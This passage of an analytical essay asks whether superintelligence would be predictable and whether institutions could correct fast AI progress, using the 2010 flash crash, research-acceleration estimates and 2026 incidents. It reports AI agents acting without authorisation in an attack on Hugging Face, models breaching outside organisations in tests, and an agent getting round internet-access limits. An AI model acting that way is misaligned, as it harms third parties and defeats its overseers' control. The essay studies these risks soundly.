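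Bostrom nevertheless argued in Hanson's 1998 symposium that unpredictability is not a necessary part of a singularity. His reasoning was roughly as follows.

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence its values.
2. Unless they make a serious mistake, it will have its creators' values and keep them.
3. Its advanced technology will give it a great ability to make the world fit those values.
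4. The creators' values will therefore largely determine what the world becomes.

Bostrom thought there might be only a fairly small number of plausible values for a superintelligence, those that influential people were likely to hold at the time. Each value defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is valued. A "track" is a course of history that, once begun, leads to one of these states. For example, a superintelligence that valued pleasure would gradually rearrange matter into whatever structures could hold the most pleasure. Bostrom accepted that people might know the track without being able to work out what those structures were.

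He also thought some predictions would not require knowing a superintelligence's values. For example, he expected it to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Arbital's discussion of means and goals helps explain why such predictions might be possible. If people found a huge alien machine, they could recognise that its cables carried electricity without knowing what the machine was for, because energy is useful for almost any purpose.

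Predicting how the world will develop requires knowing the superintelligence's values quite precisely. Suppose one superintelligence maximizes total happiness and another maximizes average happiness. A million people with a happiness of 10 each have a higher average than a billion people with a happiness of 2, but a much lower total. The two systems might make the same choice in nearly every decision in today's world and still create very different futures. Bostrom's example of a superintelligence with an unwanted goal was one that turns the universe into park benches. He found it hard to imagine why anyone would build it, but under his argument someone might do so by accident.

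The values also have to stay the same. A superintelligence has a reason to preserve its values, since a later version with different ones would stop pursuing its present goals, but it could still fail. According to Arbital, an agent that designs a more intelligent successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. A superintelligence that improved itself would therefore face much the same difficulty as the people who built it.

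Finally, the agent must be strong enough to get what it wants. A chess program that started without its queen and both rooks would lose to a grandmaster despite its intelligence. Chaos also limits how far ahead any mind can predict. AI Impacts calculates that an atom-sized uncertainty in a pinball's position grows to the size of the table's round obstacles after 12 bounces, so nobody can predict the ball's path beyond that. This limit matters less for an agent that keeps watching and correcting, because it doesn't need to predict so far ahead.

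Rival superintelligences are a bigger problem for Bostrom's argument. If two equally strong chess programs play each other, an observer knows both programs' goals, but each has an expected score of 0.5. Chess results are predictable because of the gap in strength between the players, however intelligent they are. If several superintelligences had conflicting goals and similar strength, the outcome could be very hard to predict. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent competitors, though he thought economics could predict some of their behaviour if there were.

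### Yampolskiy's case for unpredictability

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. He offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its final goals.

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could make the same decisions.
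3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

This generalizes the Deep Blue argument, but the proof applies only to people who must predict unaided. If a superintelligence announced its plan, a person could predict its next action without being able to devise the plan. The proof also rules out only completely accurate prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance and may be able to predict the overall result, so his conclusion is compatible with much of Bostrom's.

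Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky differ more over how useful such a prediction would be. Yampolskiy argues that any goal can be reached in infinitely many ways, most of them unsafe, and that in most real cases people may know the goal only vaguely, such as making the world better. This objection is stronger than the proof. Yudkowsky's passenger can predict arriving at the airport, but would also want to know whether the friend driving is likely to run over a cyclist on the way. In chess it doesn't matter which pieces a player sacrifices to win, but a superintelligence could do terrible harm while reaching a goal people approved of.

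Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI is impossible, though people can still make it safer. His proof alone doesn't establish this, because people can sometimes rule out an agent's dangerous actions without predicting which safe one it will take. A person who locks a dog in a garden can't predict where it will run, but knows it won't be hit by a car on the road. It is harder to know whether people could build a barrier that a more intelligent mind could not get past.

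### How this differs from ordinary unpredictability

In present-day society, no single goal decides the outcome. Rival parties all want to win an election, so knowing their goal isn't enough to predict the winner. Social forecasts that succeed, such as those of population, usually do so because change is slow or small surprises cancel out.

If one superintelligence became strong enough to overcome all opposition, someone who knew what it wanted might predict the broad state of the world a century ahead with more confidence than anyone can today. The details would probably be harder to predict than they are now, since they would depend on inventions and plans that no person could have thought of. This counts against the continuity view that a singularity would simply extend ordinary unpredictability, and also against Vinge's claim that everything beyond the event is unknowable.

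A chess player rated 800 points below an opponent can predict the result almost perfectly but can do very little to change it. Similarly, better foresight about a superintelligence would not give people more control over the outcome. On Bostrom's account, their main chance to influence it would come earlier, when they chose the superintelligence's values.

If several superintelligences of similar strength competed, even this new source of foresight might disappear. The broad outcome could then be hard to predict for much the same reason as a close election, and people would still be unable to foresee the competitors' methods.

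## Whether institutions could keep up with a century of change in ten years

People can object to what a machine does and correct it without understanding how the machine works. But this takes time, and some researchers expect AI to leave them much less of it.

In Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse imagine that every discovery, invention and political idea of the years 1925 to 2025 had arrived by 1935, while people went on thinking and talking at their usual rate. The table shows four episodes at a tenth of their actual length.

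| Episode | Actual length | One tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 13 days | 31 hours |
| Thalidomide on sale in West Germany, 1957–1961 | 4 years 2 months | 5 months |
| Discovery of nuclear fission to the first atomic bomb test, 1938–1945 | 6 years 7 months | 8 months |
| First scientific warning about CFCs to the treaty limiting them, 1974–1987 | 13 years | 16 months |

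President Kennedy saw photographs of the Soviet missiles on the morning of 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade of Cuba on the evening of 22 October. Many of his advisers at first favoured air strikes. If events had moved ten times faster, they would have had about 15 hours to change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, who believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

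If thinking had sped up as well, the president would in effect have had as much time as before, and history would have been the same but shorter. The argument therefore depends on technology speeding up while people do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the same mismatch as a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Biology sets some of the delays. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, harmed thousands of babies before its manufacturer withdrew it. The drug harms the fetus in the early weeks of pregnancy, so doctors could see the effect only about eight months later. If its four years of sales had taken place in five months, all of those women would have taken it before the first affected baby was born.

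### Why anyone expects such a pace

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the amount of research AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year. Companies were increasing the computing power used to run their models roughly 2.5-fold a year, and more efficient models did about ten times as much each year with the same computing power. AI still did a small part of all research, so its growth hardly affected the total. Once AI systems could do as much research as all human researchers together, the total would grow almost as fast as the AI part.

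Their estimate of how much extra research a century in a decade would take comes from the economists' equation for research, applied to the whole economy. They set *λ*, the effect of extra effort, at 0.75 and *β*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. With effort growing at 4% a year, technology then improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. To make it improve ten times as fast, effort has to jump at once by a factor of

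10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5

and then grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace as ideas get harder to find. Ten years of 40% growth is a factor of about 29, so effort has to rise roughly 620-fold in all. In their cautious scenario, training runs have stopped getting larger and AI does not speed up its own improvement, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their model that is enough for three centuries of progress.

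Research also needs experiments, and more thinking doesn't make cells divide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, but reply that overall progress is an average across fields, and that some fields, such as mathematics, need few experiments. In the others, AI could reuse old data, run simulations, and design each experiment very carefully. To allow for the delays from experiments, they require ten times as much extra research effort, and the effort they expect from AI is still well above that.

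The tenfold allowance is a guess, however, and much depends on it. In a footnote, they try a more pessimistic formula in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. The ten-million-fold increase then speeds up progress about 13 times, and they admit the case is no longer clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers, unless people agree to slow it down. That judgement relies heavily on the assumption that thinking can replace much trial and error.

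### When correction comes too late

Governments rarely handle a new technology well at first. They notice harm, try to correct it, and try again if the correction fails. This works as long as the problem has not changed too much by the time the correction takes effect.

Control engineers can say exactly how much is too much in a simple case. Suppose that a problem of size *x* grows at a rate *a*, and that people push it down with a strength *k*, in proportion to how large it was *τ* years ago, when they last measured it:

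d*x*/d*t* = *ax*(*t*) − *kx*(*t* − *τ*).

Some correction strength *k* will bring the problem under control if, and only if, the growth rate *a* times the delay *τ* is less than 1. Otherwise, a weak correction can't stop the growth, and a strong one is based on figures so out of date that it causes larger and larger swings. A growth rate of 20% a year and a delay of two years give 0.4, which is manageable. If the problem grows ten times as fast and the delay stays the same, the product is 4, and no correction strength will work.

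A change in speed alone can therefore cross a threshold, which is one meaning of "different in kind." British institutions lagged decades behind industry but caught up because the factories they regulated changed slowly enough. The formula leaves out foresight, though. A regulator who can predict how a problem will grow can act on its future size rather than relying only on last year's measurements. Fast change is most dangerous where forecasts are poor, and forecasts of new technology are among the least reliable.

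David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1923. Several refinery workers died of lead poisoning the following year, and some doctors warned about exhaust fumes, but nobody could show that the fumes harmed the public. By the 1970s the evidence was much stronger, but refineries and millions of engines relied on lead. The United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

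A defender of the continuity view can fairly point out that this happened at ordinary speed. Collingridge's dilemma is as old as technology, and people have often handled it badly. But faster change would shorten the period in which people know enough to act and can still do so easily. Suppose a product becomes indispensable in 30 years, and a study of its effects on children takes 10. Legislators have 20 years to use the results, but they would have none if the product became indispensable in three.

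Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a related problem with AI, the "evidence dilemma", in which anyone who waits to be certain that an intelligence explosion is coming will be too late to prepare. They argue for starting now, since much of the preparation would waste little if the explosion never happens.

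### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Share trading already runs too fast for people to follow, and on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, it went badly wrong. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate American futures and share trading. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints most of the report's summary, the source of the times and figures below. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies.

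| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts an automated sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed traders trade over 27,000 contracts but keep only about 200, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers halt trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon begins to rise |
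| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at sensible prices |

The company had set its program to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. High-speed traders bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the number of trades, so the program sold faster even though there were few new buyers. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, when the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

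Nobody could have worked all this out during the worst 15 seconds. The pause came from a rule that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had already programmed into its computers to stop one fall in price from setting off another. The rule didn't require anyone to identify the seller or understand the cause. Slides that SEC and CFTC (2010) prepared for a meeting later that month also date the start of the rebound to the pause. Prices rose even though the program kept selling until about 2:51, because the pause had given buyers a chance to return.

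The pause is strong evidence that people can control something much faster than themselves if they decide in advance when to stop it. But other rules made the afternoon worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Some of the staff feared a disaster they hadn't yet heard about, and many firms withdrew. Others traded by hand but could follow only a few shares, because the number of trades had risen nearly tenfold. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

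That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. They could do this because a trade is an entry in a record, but nobody can cancel the release of a virus. The exchange also controlled the computers everyone was trading on, and none of the programs was trying to get round its stopping rule. A machine that understood such a rule and had a reason to avoid it would be much harder to stop.

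Good rules also take time to develop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that suspended share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed, which made a closure more likely. The rule shut the market twice in its first four days, and the regulator withdrew it. Even this quick correction relied on trial and error, which was possible because the failure did limited damage.

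Explaining the crash took far longer than the crash itself. The regulators published their findings nearly five months later and, according to a newspaper summary quoted in Mother Jones (2010), found no market manipulation behind the crash. In 2015, American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to charges including this practice, though experts still disagree about how much he contributed.

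### More's surge

The philosopher Max More argued in Hanson's 1998 symposium that the world would slow a superintelligence down. Even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything outside a computer, it would need money and the help of people and companies, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that firms had used computers for decades before they reorganised their work enough to become noticeably more productive. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

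Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, made a similar point in the symposium in mathematical language. Any singularity disappears, he wrote, if one adds a simple term for resistance. For example, the hyperbolic equation d*I*/d*t* = *cI*² becomes

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*² − *rI*³,

where *r* measures the resistance, and growth stops when *I* reaches *c*/*r*. This removes the infinity, but it may not remove much of the speed. If *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.05, the first equation reaches infinity after 20 years. With enough resistance to cap *I* at 1,000, the second equation still reaches 500 in just over 20 years.

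More's argument has the same limitation. He was replying to Vinge, who thought that everything might change within a month or two, or even a day or two, of the first superhuman machine. The need for experiments and money, and the slowness of organisations, are strong objections to change that fast. But More accepted that progress would speed up impressively, and a century of change in ten years would fit easily within the surge he expected. The governments and courts that would have to respond are slow too, and that pace would still be too fast for a parliament that needs four years to pass a law.

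### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest recent version of this view. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish four stages: invention, when researchers develop a new AI method; innovation, when companies build products with it; adoption, when people decide to use the products; and diffusion, when use spreads widely and organisations change to take advantage of it. Invention may be very fast, but only the later stages change most people's lives.

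Narayanan and Kapoor expect these stages to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. One of their examples is a program that the hospital-records company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their hospital's patients, it missed about two-thirds of the cases. Disappointments like this make hospitals and regulators more careful. But hundreds of American hospitals were using the program before the researchers published their test, so the example also shows that institutions can adopt a tool quickly and check it later.

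They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. People could inspect systems before using them, watch for unusual behaviour and install circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, as the Chicago exchange's rule did, so they would not have to approve every action. On this view, institutions could keep up because the technology would reach the public only as fast as companies, customers and regulators allowed.

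Slow adoption is a good objection to anyone who treats a discovery as if it were already in use. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors after engineers had shown that the motors worked. But factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to get the full benefit of electricity, while a company can give an AI system much the same files and instructions it gives an employee. If AI systems can fit into existing organisations, adopting them may require less reorganisation than electricity did.

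### Whether slow adoption would protect people

Scott Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project. He, Daniel Kokotajlo and three others had published the group's *AI 2027* scenario a few months earlier. He argued that AI was already spreading unusually fast because people didn't have to wait for their institutions. Many doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots before their employers decided on a policy.

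Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish trying a product from changing how one works, and some evidence suggests that the second is slower. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using its reasoning models each day, although free users had had access to one for about six months. The figure rose to 7% within days after OpenAI released a version that chose the model for them. People had been slow to adopt a better tool, but a small change by one company made adoption much faster.

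A more serious reply is that an intelligence explosion would not depend on public adoption. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain uses its AI systems to develop better ones. The company is both the inventor and the main user, so invention and adoption are no longer separate stages. Hospitals could still be debating sepsis software while the systems inside the company became far more capable. Slow adoption might then make it harder for institutions to respond, because officials usually learn about a technology's dangers from seeing people use it.

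The later part of the scenario does need factories and robots, and it relies on competition to loosen the rules on building them. The United States and China set up special economic zones where robot builders can avoid the usual regulations, because each government fears falling behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue similarly that a country that waived its permit rules could soon have most of the world's industry. Governments have relaxed rules in wartime, but they have also kept expensive rules despite foreign competition, and such competition doesn't stop voters from objecting to new factories.

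Narayanan and Kapoor can also reply that capability inside a company does not automatically become power outside it. Someone who designs a dangerous virus with AI, for example, still needs materials and a laboratory, so governments can put defences at those points. This would probably stop many attackers, but a defence that works 99 times out of 100 might not be enough, because the virus has to escape only once.

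In a November 2025 article, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until there was strong AGI, roughly a system that can do almost everything the best people can do. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether such a system is near. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the history of electricity would be a reliable guide if it is.

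### Whether AI could speed up institutions too

Officials might keep pace by using AI to watch for early signs of harm, draft laws, forecast their effects and help governments negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could examine both sides' secrets, find an agreement and then erase their memory of the secrets.

Suppose a regulator now takes four years to deal with a new danger: two to gather evidence, one to write rules, and one for hearings, votes and court challenges. If AI reduced the first three years to almost nothing, the regulator would still need about a year, so it would be only four times as fast. To be ten times as fast, it would have to finish everything in less than five months, which would also mean shortening the hearings and votes, when the public gets to object.

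Some of these delays come from habits that people could change. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice. Still, several countries authorised the vaccine within a year of learning of the virus, while earlier vaccines had often taken a decade or more. Institutions can evidently move much faster in an emergency, but governments put other work aside to deal with Covid, and they could not do that for ten emergencies at once.

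MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think officials can leave every problem to a future superintelligence, even one that shares human aims. Some dangers may arise before AI can help with them, and someone who uses AI to seize power will not use it to give that power back. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians serve fixed terms. Leaders may also ignore good advice, as they often do now, or be unable to choose between AI advisers that disagree.

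Officials could remove the last delay by letting AI make the decisions as well. Institutions might then respond quickly enough, but people would no longer correct the course of events themselves. They would depend on AI to detect the right harms and give them enough weight, and they might have no time to check. This would be a greater break with the past than fast change alone, because even slow nineteenth-century parliaments made their own decisions.

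The other possibility is to slow the technology down. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Governments could require a pause when that sign appears, much as the Chicago exchange required one when prices fell suddenly. The pauses in AI training in 2026, by contrast, mostly followed incidents. The exchange could measure prices instantly and stop everyone's trading at once, but nobody can yet measure AI's share of research so precisely, and no authority can stop the work in every country.

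## What AI development in 2025 and 2026 shows so far

In 2026, nobody could measure exactly how much AI was speeding up AI research, but AI companies had begun to try, and one let outside researchers check its work. These attempts, along with two years of test scores and a series of serious incidents, make it possible to apply the five tests to AI development.

### How predictable the progress was

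The research organisation Epoch AI rates AI models on its Capabilities Index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. From then until June 2026, the best score rose in nearly a straight line, by about 14 points a year.

In August 2025, a forecaster could have drawn this straight line through the scores of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and GPT-5, then extended it. The table compares the extended line with the score of each later model that set a record.

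| Model | Release | Score on the extended line | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.5 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.4 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.5 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.4 | 162.5 |

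The largest error is just over two points, or about two months of progress. The exercise makes the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they would have been at the time, because it uses scores from September 2026, and Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests.

The same method would have failed badly a year earlier. Before the reasoning models, the best score was rising by about 6 points a year. Extending that line would have given a score of about 144 in June 2026, nearly 19 points too low. It is also unclear when the pace changed. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and estimated that the pace had gone from about 8 points a year to about 15.

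The trend may have changed again in late 2026. Using scores up to June, Epoch projected a record score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164.5 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Globaia, a website that charts the index, gives it 174, the top of that range. But the two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, since Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 and Epoch's September table gives it 126. A single model also isn't enough to establish whether the line has become steeper.

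Another popular measure is the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimates this length. In May 2026 METR said its results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The best systems had reached that level, so the measure could no longer show whether progress was speeding up.

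An accurate forecast of the index in August 2025 would also have left out most of what people wanted to know, including that Anthropic would hold the record the following June and that a month later a group of AI agents would take part in an attack on another company.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figures depend partly on Claude's assessment of its own role.

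If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time. In September the writer Ramez Naam, who was sceptical that an intelligence explosion had begun, read OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat.

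METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside check. Before it, nearly all the evidence had come from the companies themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and examined internal data. They compared the recent rate of improvement with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

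| What METR estimated | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, for tasks with clear specifications | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models, on its version of Epoch's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible reasons for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Catching up could also explain part of the difference, because a company that closes a gap improves faster than the field as a whole. In September 2025, Anthropic's best public model was about 3 points behind GPT-5 on Epoch's index, and by June 2026 its best model was slightly ahead of OpenAI's.

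METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is now moving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

People outside Anthropic could hardly have observed this acceleration directly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that it came from internal models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. The future of AI was therefore easier to predict inside the company than outside it, much as Chislenko's "Concept Horizon" depended on the observer's position.

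Staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is three times the gain Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate whether AI's improvement of itself already sustains an acceleration, and far above METR's estimate for the company. The staff's figure and METR's could both be right if much of the work can't be sped up. For example, if training runs and experiments that AI did not shorten took up 45% of the time, a twelvefold gain on everything else would make the whole process about twice as fast.

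But the twelvefold figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved enormously since, so it may no longer slow programmers down, but they may still overestimate how much it helps. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the survey's size and wording, among other things, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

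Anthropic's next public risk report, in August, said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

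This complicates any plan for governments to agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun. If the sign were a doubling of the pace of research, estimates ranging from 1.3 to 3 times would leave people disagreeing about whether it had appeared.

METR's readers can't check its estimate very well either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was behind the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. That worry is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR took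 no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic decided what METR could publish.

If METR is right, the acceleration was greater than people who follow AI closely had expected. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

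The *AI 2027* scenario now looks more accurate than it did at first. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. After METR's report, thezvi judged that the acceleration of research was several months ahead of the scenario. Both may be right, because the AI Futures Project was assessing what AI systems could do, while thezvi was assessing how much they were speeding up research.

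In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's methods improve 50% faster in early 2026 and about twice as fast by the end of the year. METR's figure covers all progress, including progress from more computing power. If better methods and more computing power had each contributed half of earlier progress, and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve 2.8 times as fast to raise the total rate to 1.9 times its earlier level. On that assumption, Anthropic was ahead of the fictional company, but a true figure near 1.3 would put it behind.

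### Agents that acted without permission

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together in ways the company had not authorised and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until more than a week after the attack began, when Hugging Face had already made it public. In late August METR published an independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

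Researchers had warned for years that an AI system might pursue a goal by means its developer never intended, though they could not foresee when or where this would happen. The delay is more worrying than the failure to predict the date. The Chicago exchange's automatic pause had worked within seconds, but whatever safeguards OpenAI had in July 2026 did not stop its agents from reaching another company.

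Several responses followed within three months. The dates below come from the companies' announcements and from news agencies.

| Date, 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks and delays its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organisations during tests, reports halting some evaluations and pausing riskier training for several weeks |
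| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses much of the training and use of its most capable models after an agent gets round limits on its internet access |
| Late September | News reports say OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests |
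| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors |

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Amodei's appeal to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, then coordinating across the industry and between countries. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, but Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, did not.

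A defender of the continuity view can see ordinary correction in these events. Something went wrong, people investigated it, and the companies stopped work they considered unsafe. OpenAI gave up a product launch because the product failed its tests, as a responsible car maker would. This all happened within months, whereas nineteenth-century Britain took decades to limit children's hours in its mills. People could decide that an agent should not have attacked another company without understanding every step in its reasoning.

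The same events can also show how limited the correction was. The pauses mostly came after harm or a near miss, and another agent evaded its limits within weeks of OpenAI's first pause. Each company decided for itself when to stop and start again, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and the White House did not want to make them all slow down.

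The pauses were also short compared with the pace of progress. At 14 points a year, Epoch's index rises about half a point in two weeks, less than the uncertainty in a typical new model's score. By November both companies were releasing stronger systems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new model for the hardest projects. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded to the risks by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters. These events are consistent with a successful correction, in which a safer model replaced the one OpenAI had shelved, but also with a company returning to the race as soon as it could.

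There is fairly good evidence that developers can control individual systems, since they could still switch a model off, keep it from customers or change its training. There is little evidence yet that anyone can control the overall pace of development. METR's estimate of a doubled rate covers the same months when Anthropic paused some of its work and its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. METR also reported no bottleneck serious enough to prevent further acceleration. If problems grow twice as fast, people can wait only half as long before it is too late to correct them, so institutions would have to become faster just to keep the control they have.

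### How expecting a singularity could change it

In June 2025, a year before these incidents, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But he expected daily life to change gradually, with each new wonder soon becoming routine. He argued that exponential progress always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, though it is one smooth curve. Kelly had used much the same fact to show that a singularity will always seem near, while Altman used it to explain why people living through one might find it bearable.

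In his essay, Altman holds both that something unprecedented has begun and that people will adapt to it as they have before, two views this debate usually keeps apart. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", an early form of the loop Good described. His forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of new insights looks reasonable so far. But people can get used to each change without having any say in where the changes lead. Altman recognised part of this problem, since he wanted developers to solve alignment, which means making AI pursue what people want, before making superintelligence widely available.

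A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others warns that the pace of AI development could become uncontrollable within years, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. The warning comes partly from people who help lead the companies whose pace worries them. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. Extrapolation worked well for Epoch's index until mid-2026, but it would have failed across the change in 2024, so the 2028 date may be too early or too late.

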